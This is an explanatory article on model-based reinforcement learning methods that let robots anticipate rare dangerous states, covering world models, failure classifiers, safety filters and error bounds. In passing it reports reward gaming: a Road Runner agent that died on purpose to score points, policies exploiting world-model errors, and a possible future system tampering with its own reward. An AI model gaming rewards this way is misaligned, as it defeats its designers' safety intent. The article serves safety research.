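# Model-based reinforcement learning for anticipating rarely observed dangerous states

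## The problem of dangers a policy has rarely seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the result of each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a second learned part, which predicts what will follow from each action. Engineers value this predictor because it can reduce the practice a robot needs. It might also make robots safer, since a program that can predict an accident could learn to avoid it without ever having one. The hope is strongest for accidents that almost never happen, but the predictor has the least data about them.

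A delivery robot carries parcels through an office building with an open staircase at the end of one corridor. Its state at any moment includes its position and speed, the weight of its load, whether the floor is wet, and where people are standing. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) formally defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far, together with its task, to a probability for each possible action. The robot receives a reward for each parcel it delivers and a large penalty if it falls.

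A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. (Zhu points out that people also use the term for video generators and whole simulators, but the narrow sense is the useful one for safety.) Suppose the robot moves at one metre per second and the model works in steps of a tenth of a second. Given the state "one metre from the top step" and the action "keep going", the model predicts "90 centimetres from the top step". It can then use that prediction as its next input and repeat the process. This chain of predictions is an imagined rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. After ten steps, the imagined robot is at the edge, but the real one has not moved. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses for rollouts: comparing candidate actions just before the agent acts, supplying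 practice material for training a policy, and testing a policy that someone else has built.

A robot lying at the bottom of the stairs is in a failure state, a state that is itself harmful. A robot 20 centimetres from the top of the stairs and moving too fast for its brakes has caused no harm yet, but it is in an irrecoverable state because no action can now prevent the fall. The term "dangerous state" covers both. Most systems that try to avoid such states include a failure classifier and a safety filter. The failure classifier is a learned component that classifies real or imagined states as failure states or not. The safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it leads towards danger.

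### Why rarity defeats trial and error

An agent with neither a world model nor prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) regard this as the fundamental problem with safe reinforcement learning.

If a puddle forms at the top of the stairs on average once in a million steps, and the steps are independent, a robot's chance of encountering it at least once in 100,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 9.5%. The robot would need about 693,000 steps for a 50% chance of encountering it and about three million for a 95% chance.

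One encounter is also unlikely to be enough. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, built a simulated arena that closely resembles the staircase problem. An agent collects apples on a platform with no walls and can fall off the side. A standard agent without a world model learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. If the delivery robot needed as many encounters, and had one every million steps, it would need about 900 million steps.

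Rarity also makes it harder to learn from the dangerous events that do appear in the training data. A network learns by averaging, over a batch of data, how each example would change its parameters, and this average is the gradient. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compared an estimate of the gradient from all the data with one that counts only the rare critical events. If ordinary data contribute nothing on average, both estimates are correct on average, but the estimate from all the data is much noisier. Under a further simplifying assumption, its variance is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the event's probability. For the puddle, p is one in a million, so the factor is at least a million. Real training satisfies these assumptions only approximately, so the figure is only a rough guide. Liu and Feng also point out that as a system gets safer, its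 own experience contains fewer critical events.

A policy can even forget how to avoid a danger it has already learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that a standard agent returns to the same catastrophes for as long as it keeps learning. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of its recent experience, the network stops training on them, and the policy drifts back. Saunders and colleagues measured this drift in the video game Pong, with one zone of the screen forbidden. An agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the zone in about 1.2% of episodes. The rate fell to zero when they froze learning and made the agent always pick its most probable action. During learning, the probability the policy gave to the forbidden move varied between one in a billion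 and 0.3.

Lipton and colleagues kept dangerous states in a permanent store and trained a separate network on them, the "fear model", to estimate the probability that a catastrophe lies within a set number of steps. The agent is penalised in proportion to that estimate. The fear model is a precursor of the failure classifier. It stopped the relapses in toy environments, but the agent still had to have accidents before the model could learn from them.

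### Perfect in training, dangerous afterwards

Even an agent that could have all its accidents in a simulator might be unsafe in a new environment. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested this in a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell, where only the layout changed. Agents that performed perfectly on the training layouts failed on some new ones, often by walking into the lava rather than running out of time. The standard agent still had this problem after training on 1,000 layouts.

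Two simple remedies reduced catastrophes in the grid. One was an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, whose averaged estimates decided the action. The other was a simple safety filter, a classifier that learned which moves had led into lava and blocked them, so that the agent took its next-best move instead. The classifier was probably too cautious, though, and stopped the agent from solving some layouts.

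Kenton and colleagues then turned to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Combining five agents by voting or averaging worked about as badly as using a single agent. The researchers suspect this is because of the delay between the mistake and the harm. In the grid, the agent enters lava one step after the wrong move. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in lava a few steps later, unable to change course in mid-air. The agent cannot recover once it jumps, even though nothing on the screen looks like a failure yet. Disagreement within the ensemble did help predict a catastrophe one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less when the window was ten steps or the agents had trained on more levels.

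These are small games, and the agents had no world model. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on experience alone, because the agents had encountered lava repeatedly, while the delivery robot has probably never encountered a puddle.

### Origins in AI safety

In May 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a setting he called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. The learner can consult an overseer who can judge any transcript of observations and actions, including transcripts of episodes that never took place, so training against catastrophes can start before the learner acts in the real world. Searching exhaustively for bad transcripts takes exponential time, so Christiano suggested having an adversary play the environment and try to produce a catastrophe, then adding every success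 to the training data. The scheme assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. It also requires the overseer to disregard transcripts whose observations are so implausible that the agent should not be held responsible for what happens.

A month later Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues included "safe exploration" among the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They gave the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. They accepted that engineers can write fixed rules for a robot helicopter that comes too close to the ground, but doubted that anyone could list in advance every way of failing at a task like running a power grid. They suggested, among other things, letting an agent explore freely where even its worst action does limited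 harm and, if a model is available, using it to check whether an action would leave that region. The idea is attractive for rare dangers because, as Saunders and colleagues pointed out, a model-based agent might learn a good world model by exploring only safe regions, and then work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid substances to which no human has ever been exposed.

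Jan Leike and colleagues make the case more fully in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model is a network that learns from people's judgments how good a situation is. With ordinary feedback, people can only judge what the agent has already done. An agent that plans with a world model can apply the reward model to outcomes it has only predicted, and so can avoid an unacceptable outcome before it happens. They also warned that it might be very hard to generate states the agent has never visited, and that the resulting videos might miss important details or make no sense to people.

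Two later studies, both involving members of that team, put the proposal into practice with a method called ReQueST. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained a world model on random exploration, used it to synthesise hypothetical behaviour, had a simulated user label the results, and trained a reward model on the labels. Rahtz and colleagues repeated this with real people in the apple arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring it while trying not to fall, and labelling took another ten hours. There were 3 to 20 times fewer falls with the resulting agent than with the standard one, and all the falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes. But the agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

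### Four conditions

The apple arena makes the approach look straightforward, but several things had to go right there at once. A world model protects an agent from a rare danger only if all of the following hold:

1. Prediction: the world model predicts the path into danger correctly.
2. Reach: the imagined rollouts actually get to the danger.
3. Recognition: the failure classifier, or a person, identifies the danger when it appears in a rollout.
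4. Action: a safe action is still available, and the agent takes it.

Predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, as Wang and colleagues stress in their survey. Each condition can fail while the others hold.

A state is in-distribution if it resembles the data the model was trained on, such as a dry corridor on a working day. An unseen combination joins parts that each occurred in training but never together. For example, a robot may have driven on wet floors and passed the staircase, but never passed the staircase on a wet floor. Extrapolation is prediction where some quantity lies outside the range covered in training, as when a robot that has carried at most ten kilograms carries twenty. Unseen combinations and extrapolation both bring epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment,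 such as whether somebody will step out of an office in the next second, and more data would not remove it. A planner should treat epistemic uncertainty as a warning that the rollout may be wrong.

A world model can predict a safe outcome when the real one is dangerous. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing driving world models, Vista and GEM, dashcam footage from the last moments before real crashes. Every clip ended in a collision, yet the models often generated a future without one. The team attributes this to the training data. Crashes are rare in driving logs, and risky moments nearly always end well because the people who record the logs resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The team then trained a model on a mixture of routine driving and 6,194 crash clips, with extra weight on the parts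 of the image that other road users occupy. This model anticipated collisions more faithfully and kept false alarms relatively low.

In robot manipulation, however, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) fine-tuned a world model only on successful demonstrations, and the model still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. Similarly, Rahtz and colleagues found no significant change in their agent's safety after they removed every trajectory with a fall from the world model's training data.

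These results are probably compatible. An arm that stops short differs only slightly from one that reaches its target, and its motion follows from the robot's own commands, which the model receives as input. In the apple arena, the labellers marked the neighbourhood of the edge as bad, so the model had to predict only the approach to the edge, not the fall. A crash often depends on what another driver does, which the model has to predict itself. Rahtz and colleagues describe a task with no such neighbourhood, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and is safe until its gripper opens.

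A perfectly accurate model produces rare events only as often as they happen in the real world. Each time the apple-collecting agent planned, it compared 128 imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or 12,800 steps in total. If the delivery robot planned the same way and its model produced the puddle at the true rate of one in a million steps, only about one planning round in eighty would contain it. Random actions are a poor way to find even harmless rare events. Of the first 500 trajectories that Rahtz and colleagues generated at random, only about ten showed the agent eating an apple.

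Searching deliberately for dangerous trajectories does better. Reddy and colleagues looked for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). One choice of J is large when the predicted reward is low, which steers the search towards the behaviour that the current reward model rates worst. The term log p(τ) measures how plausible the world model finds the trajectory, and λ sets its weight. If λ is zero, the search can return nonsensical trajectories that no user could label, and if λ is too high, it stays among familiar events. A similar trade-off arises when a planner can run only a few rollouts per decision. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes using those rollouts for the most likely future and for credible alternatives that could change what counts as safe.

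In a two-dimensional navigation task, Reddy and colleagues' reward model learned to identify every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the study's simulated users always knew which states were unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues expect people to recognise danger in tasks of current interest, but not necessarily when a future system tampers with its own reward in ways people cannot see.

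Learned classifiers can also miss dangers that look unlike their training examples. Saunders and colleagues trained a network to copy a human overseer who blocked fatal moves in the game Road Runner. It worked until the agent, after 16 million frames, began to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. That position looked unlike the training examples, and the network failed to block the fatal moves. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer. Even a world model that predicted each of those deaths exactly would not have changed the network's decisions.

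The Road Runner agent died on purpose because dying at the right moment let it repeat an easy level and score more points. A larger reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty for failure, so Leike and colleagues thought that blocking an action can work better than penalizing it. Blocking requires that some acceptable action remain. When Kenton and colleagues' classifier rejected every action, the episode ended, which is not an option for a robot in motion.

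Often a safe action was available earlier but no longer is. Saunders and colleagues observe that an agent about to lose a point in Pong often cannot save it, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. Suppose the delivery robot travels at one metre per second and needs half a metre to brake. With steps of a tenth of a second, a rollout must look at least five steps ahead. A four-step rollout first predicts the fall when the edge is 40 centimetres away, which is too late to stop. Lipton and colleagues had the same problem when they set their fear model's warning distance too short, and it gave warnings only in states from which catastrophe was already inevitable. A longer horizon leaves more room to brake, but each predicted state inherits the errors of the one before it, so the extra steps are also the least reliable.

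## Simulated robots that look a few steps ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) is based on the premise that looking a short way ahead may often be enough to avoid harm, as when a car brakes for a pedestrian. Its method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains a policy largely on short imagined rollouts and imposes a fixed penalty whenever a rollout reaches a failure state.

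The engineer supplies a function that identifies failure states, for example by checking whether the robot's head touches the ground. The engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics in advance. Because the function is supplied, SMBPO meets the third of the four conditions, recognition, without having to learn it.

### How large the penalty must be

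Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth 0.99^10, or about 0.90, now. The value of an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Thomas and colleagues make every failure state permanent, so the agent stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step. They then work out how large C must be for every safe action to have a higher value than every unsafe action (one that leads to a dangerous state).

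Their proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that failures follow quickly. From any irrecoverable state, the agent reaches a failure state within H* steps, whatever it does. The best an unsafe action can offer is therefore H* steps at the highest reward, r_max, followed by the trap. Its value is at most

(r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure for ever. Even if it received the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, the value would be r_min/(1 − γ). Safe actions always score higher if the first quantity is below the second, and solving that inequality for C gives

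C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H* is 10. An unsafe action can earn at most about 9.6 before the trap, and the trap then subtracts about 90 times C, so C must exceed about 0.11. This threshold rises to about 1.7 for an H* of 100 and 151 for an H* of 500. The threshold grows exponentially with H* because discounting shrinks a distant penalty much more than the rewards collected on the way there.

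H* is a number of steps, so it depends on how long each step is. If the delivery robot brakes steadily, it takes one second to stop over half a metre. H* is then about 10 with steps of 0.1 seconds and about 100 with steps of 0.01 seconds.

If C is too small, failing on purpose can be the best policy, as it was for the Road Runner agent. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

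### From the proof to a working program

The formula for C holds for an agent that knows the true dynamics. To cover a learned world model, Thomas and colleagues let the model output a set of possible next states, and call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true one. The agent then evaluates each action by assuming the worst state in its set at every step. With a calibrated model, these pessimistic values are never higher than the true ones, so if some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Far from the training data, though, a calibrated model must include many next states in its set, so there may be no action that reaches the threshold, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

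The program they ran works as follows:

1. The robot takes random actions in a simulator, and the program stores every transition, meaning a state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state and reward from all the stored transitions. Each network outputs a probability distribution, whose spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty.
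3. The program calculates C from the formula, using the lowest and highest rewards so far.
4. It picks real states from the store and runs the current policy forward from each of them for ten steps in imagination, choosing one network at random for each step.
5. The policy and the value estimates train on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined transitions. A failure state always has the value −C/(1 − γ).
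6. The robot runs another episode with the new policy, and the program returns to step 2.

The fifth step lets the policy learn about irrecoverable states that nobody labelled. If every continuation from a state ends in the trap, the trap's low value spreads backwards to that state, and the policy learns to turn away before reaching it.

This program departs from the theory in two ways. The ensemble's predictions may not include the true next state. Thomas and colleagues also averaged over the networks instead of taking the worst case, because averaging worked better in practice. They suspect that the worst case was too cautious and hampered exploration. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the program, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

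### Four robots learning to run

The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid fail when they fall over, and the two-legged Cheetah fails when its head touches the ground. All four are rewarded for moving forward. The standard versions of three of these tasks also give a bonus for staying upright, which Thomas and colleagues removed so that the reward would not already include the safety rule.

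Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with a version that had no penalty, a version with the bonus restored, and four methods that have no world model. One of these four, Recovery RL, hands control to a separate recovery policy when a learned estimate of risk is high. The others constrain, filter or penalise risky actions. Over five runs of each method, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than these four "with a fraction of the violations". The paper plots the violations as curves and gives no counts, so the size of that fraction is uncertain. The version without a penalty learned about as fast as SMBPO but fell more often.

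Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, reran SMBPO on the same four robots, three times each. It again earned large returns with few violations and did much better than two of the same model-free methods. But their own method, which has no world model, did about as well, so a world model is one good way to reduce falls in these tasks but not the only one. Their method trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to a failure state, and stops an episode early when that probability is too high. It was slightly worse than SMBPO on Ant and Cheetah, where it needed more examples of failure early on, and better on Hopper and Humanoid.

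Falls are not rare here either, because a Hopper taking random actions soon topples over, so the stored data contain falls from the beginning. Ten-step rollouts from stored states reach only states within ten steps of somewhere the robot has already been. *Mind Dreamer*, a method that starts rollouts elsewhere, calls this kind of imagination a "prisoner of history". This limit hardly matters for a Hopper near its tipping point, because a fall is always close by, but the delivery robot might have no stored state within ten steps of a puddle.

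### How errors grow with the horizon

Raising the horizon would extend the reach, but errors would then accumulate over more steps. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the total. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and the true environment multiplies the difference between two states by at most L per step. After k steps, the rollout is off by at most

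ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

Suppose ε is one centimetre. If L is 1, the errors add up to 10 centimetres after ten steps. If L is 0.8, the environment damps them and they never exceed 5 centimetres. If L is 1.2, the bound is 26 centimetres after ten steps and 187 after twenty. The last case applies to a robot losing its balance, because a small difference in lean grows as it topples. The bound holds only if the one-step error stays below ε in every state the rollout visits, and a rollout that has drifted may visit states unlike any in the data.

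The chance of an error also grows with the length of the rollout. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step rollout has no errors about 90% of the time, and a 50-step rollout about 60% of the time.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, is the standard bound on how much a world model's errors can affect its estimate of a policy's value. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the estimate is off by at most γεR_max/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states for any state and action. With γ at 0.99, R_max at 1 and ε at 1%, the bound is 99, while the largest possible value is 100. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods keep their rollouts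 under about ten steps.

The lemma is too pessimistic, however, because it can count the same lost value more than once. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a tighter bound that grows less than proportionally with the model's error. Counting each rollout as lost from its first mistake onwards gives an error of about 50 in the same example, which is still half of everything the agent could earn.

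*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) disputes that error accumulation is the real problem. It describes the growth as linear in the horizon and the best one can hope for in general, and points out that popular model-free methods often do worse when planning. Part of the disagreement with the survey comes from using different scales. The largest possible value grows with 1/(1 − γ), so an error that grows quadratically in absolute terms grows linearly as a share of that value. The note's substantive point is that a model with a small ε in the lemma's sense would generate real observations most of the time. If rollouts quickly turn into impossible states, the one-step error was probably never small in that sense. For rare dangers, this means that a short horizon limits accumulation but can't correct a model that is wrong about wet floors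 at the first step.

### Why a policy finds the errors

Training usually minimises the average error over the data, but the lemma depends on the largest error anywhere. Suppose the delivery robot has recorded 100,000 transitions, and in one of them it brakes on a puddle and slides. A world model that predicts a normal stop there and is perfect everywhere else has an average error of 0.001%. A model that is wrong by 0.01% on every transition, including the puddle, has an average error ten times as high, so choosing by average error would reject it even though it would be much safer near the stairs.

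The survey also gives a version of the lemma that uses average error, with a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Reinforcement learning tries to change the policy, so this term grows as training succeeds.

As the policy changes, it also learns to prefer whatever the world model rates highly, and an action can be rated highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good in reality, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed. The plan with the highest predicted value will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. For the delivery robot, a model that doesn't account for the puddle predicts a short stopping distance everywhere. A policy rewarded for faster deliveries then learns to go as fast as that distance allows around the staircase corner,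 where the error does the most harm.

Wrongly predicting danger is less harmful than missing it, but the error lasts longer. If the model predicts that a safe corridor ends in a fall, the policy avoids the corridor and collects no data there to correct the mistake. When the model misses a real danger, the robot enters the corridor and has an accident, and the next round of training corrects the model.

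Researchers call the first kind of mistake-seeking model exploitation. Ensembles help reduce it because separately trained networks are less likely to share the same error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that ensembles have worked well in world models that predict readings from the robot's own body. It examines their limits in latent models, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state changes.

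### Switching to a cautious policy

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent world model of this kind to decide when a robot should stop pursuing reward. The model learns from camera images to predict future states, rewards and costs, where a cost is a separate score for breaking a safety rule. The robot has two policies, called actors, both trained on futures the model predicts. The control actor maximises reward. The safe actor minimises predicted cost while imitating the control actor, so that it remains useful for the task. Another network learns to tell the two actors' actions apart, and the safe actor is trained to produce actions that this network cannot distinguish from the control actor's.

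At every step, the world model predicts what would happen if the control actor stayed in control for the whole horizon and adds up the predicted costs. If the sum exceeds a budget, the safe actor chooses the next action. This is a safety filter whose fallback is a learned policy.

Oseni and colleagues tested Nightmare Dreamer in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks with safety rules. They used the easiest of three versions of a task in which the robot earns reward by moving in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a boundary. With two simple robots, a point and a car, Nightmare Dreamer kept the cost below the budget and came close to zero. It trained for one million steps, while the model-free methods they compared it with trained for ten million. They report that it overtook those methods with as little as a twentieth of the steps.

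These results are promising for efficiency, but they don't test rare or irreversible harm. A robot that circles near a boundary will cross it often while learning, and can then drive back. A filter that reacts a little late loses a few points in this task, but the same delay would send the delivery robot down the stairs. Oseni and colleagues also leave comparison with other model-based safety methods to future work.

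*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) made that kind of comparison on a wider range of tasks. Its method, SPOWL, plans only three steps ahead with its world model and uses learned estimates for the costs and rewards beyond that. It also trains a cautious policy to keep long-term cost close to zero.

Most of their design deals with how much predicted cost a plan may have. A strict fixed limit stopped the robot from exploring and learning, while a loose one let violations rise steeply. Counting only the costs within the three-step horizon made matters worse, because the planner could detect danger too late. The early predictions were also too optimistic, a measured example of the average-error problem. They attribute this to the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples in the data.

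SPOWL therefore has no fixed limit. It rolls out the cautious policy in the world model, averages the predicted reward and cost, and keeps only plans that are at least as good on both. It then uses the long-term estimates to compare the best plan's next action with the cautious policy's, and takes the policy's action if the plan's is worse on reward or cost. The plan's action passed this check and was used more than 60% of the time.

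The table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2, the planner it builds on, which ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, an earlier safe method that also uses a world model. The robots are a simple point, a four-legged Ant and a dog-like Doggo, and each must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The last column is the average cost per step during training multiplied by the five million training steps.

| Task | Method | Final reward per episode | Final cost per episode | Total cost during training |
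|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
| DoggoGoal1 | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | 143,000 |
| | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | 130,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 329,500 |
| AntGoal1 | SPOWL | 38.9 | 2.0 | 137,500 |
| | SafeDreamer | 0.2 | 0 | 109,000 |
| | TD-MPC2 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 341,000 |

On the simple robot, SPOWL greatly reduces cost with almost no loss of reward. On the legged robots, it loses about a third of its reward. SafeDreamer's zero costs there are less impressive because its robots had hardly learned the task.

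### Learning about danger without meeting it

The last column of the table shows a problem for training real robots this way. SPOWL's final cost on PointGoal1 is 1.5 per episode, but it accumulated about 66,500 units of cost during training. Latyshev and colleagues call violations early in training the most notable limitation of their work. They say safe exploration involves a central conflict, since learning an accurate world model requires encountering potentially unsafe states, while avoiding every violation would require complete knowledge of the hazards beforehand. The usual compromise is to allow a limited amount of cost, which they say also limits how safe the final policy can be.

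Other methods also depend on unsafe experience, in different ways. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, break long tasks into nearby subgoals so that the world model has to predict only a short way ahead. Before training the policies, their robot takes 30,000 random steps to provide data for the world model and the failure classifier. The classifier's stored examples are a balanced mixture of safe and unsafe states, so that the rarer kind is not outnumbered, and this balance is possible only if the robot has some unsafe states to store. *SAMBA* (2020), which compares another set of safe learning methods, states that nobody can guarantee total safety without strong assumptions about the dynamics or a safe policy to start from. None of the methods it tested had zero violations.

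This circle can sometimes be avoided, because "learning what danger looks like" means learning both which states count as failures and which actions lead to them. The first doesn't require an accident, since an engineer can specify the failure states, as in SMBPO, or people can label imagined states, as in ReQueST. Safe experience can sometimes teach the second, as Saunders and colleagues hoped. If the delivery robot practises braking in the middle of a long corridor, it learns its stopping distance, which is the same beside the stairs. It can also learn about wet floors by sliding where there is nothing to hit. The wet staircase is then only a new combination of things it has learned separately, but whether a neural network combines them correctly has to be tested.

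Looking ahead does not help when the danger depends on dynamics that never occur in safe experience. If the robot has never driven on a wet floor, imagined practice will not reveal the longer stopping distance. Raising the penalty C will not help either, because it applies only to failures that appear in the data or in a rollout, and here the model predicts none. The engineer then has to supply the missing knowledge, for example as a rough physical model of friction, or the robot has to be cautious wherever its world model has little data. Some methods do the latter by treating uncertain predictions as failures. This requires no example of the danger, but it does require a reliable signal that the situation is unfamiliar.

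## A robot arm that treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous

A simulated car moves at one metre per second and can steer left, right or straight ahead. It must keep out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Its world model learned from images of earlier drives, none of which entered the rectangle. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, gave this model steering commands that take the car into the rectangle. The model predicted that the car would reach the rectangle and then jump to a safe spot elsewhere.

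World models that generate images often turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar outputs, and every familiar output here showed the car outside the rectangle. The failure classifier doesn't help, because it receives an image of a car in a safe place. A policy trained on these rollouts would learn that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, therefore checks both what each prediction shows and how reliable it is. If the world model has too little data to support a prediction, UNISafe counts the predicted state as a failure state, even if it looks safe.

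### Scoring a rollout by its worst moment

UNISafe extends an earlier safety filter for robots that work from camera images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced that filter for accidents that are easy to recognise but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. People label images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on those labels detects failures from the world model's latent state rather than the image itself.

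The classifier gives each state s a margin ℓ(s), which is negative for failure states and positive for the rest. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows an action, and the maximum is over all the actions available. In other words, the value is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it always takes the safest action. The idea comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Exact solutions are practical only for small problems, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning inside the world model.

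If a rollout has margins of 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7, its value is −0.2, the lowest margin. The robot was in a failure state at the third step, and nothing that happens later can make up for it. Adding the margins like ordinary rewards would give 1.4 despite the failure. SMBPO needed a carefully chosen penalty to stop rewards from outweighing a failure, but this method needs no such penalty because its value doesn't include rewards. Irrecoverable states also have negative values, because even the safest actions from them lead to failure.

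When a policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its value. If the value is above a small positive threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a fallback policy, trained to choose the action with the highest value, takes over. The proposed action can come from any source, including a person with a remote control.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen, but the value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

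Nakamura and colleagues then trained a filter for a real arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles, using 1,000 trajectories of random movement, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. They tested it on a policy that tended to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one Skittle fell out.

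The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder handled the new bags well enough, but the world model had not been trained on data showing how a stiffer bag moves. They write that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

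### Measuring unfamiliarity

UNISafe adds a number u to each imagined step to represent epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car) predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks train on the same data but start from different random weights. As in SMBPO, each predicts a bell curve whose spread represents aleatoric uncertainty.

To measure only the disagreement between the curves, Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence. It is the entropy of the average of all the curves minus the average entropy of the individual curves, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For two networks whose curves have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it simplifies to

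u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)).

Suppose the two networks predict the delivery robot's stopping distance. If both predict 50 centimetres, u is zero, however large σ is. If one predicts 50 and the other 90, with a σ of 10 centimetres, u is about 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69. If σ is 40 centimetres, u is only 0.12, because each network's predicted spread covers the other's prediction.

The measure depends on both the state and the action in each step. This matters because the toy car's impossible jump ends in a familiar place, so a check on that place alone would find nothing unusual. In a test with the car, a filter built with a detector based only on how common the predicted state was recognised 56% of unsafe states. Using a similar detector for the state and action together raised this to 87%, and using the ensemble measure raised it to 95%.

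UNISafe also needs a threshold above which a step counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. For their experiment with a Jenga tower, the procedure was as follows:

1. They set aside 30 trajectories that the world model had not trained on.
2. For each one, they found the level of u that 90% of its steps stayed below.
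3. They sorted these 30 levels and took the 28th smallest as the threshold ε. (The rank is 90% of 31, rounded up.)

If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the 30, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will fall below ε.

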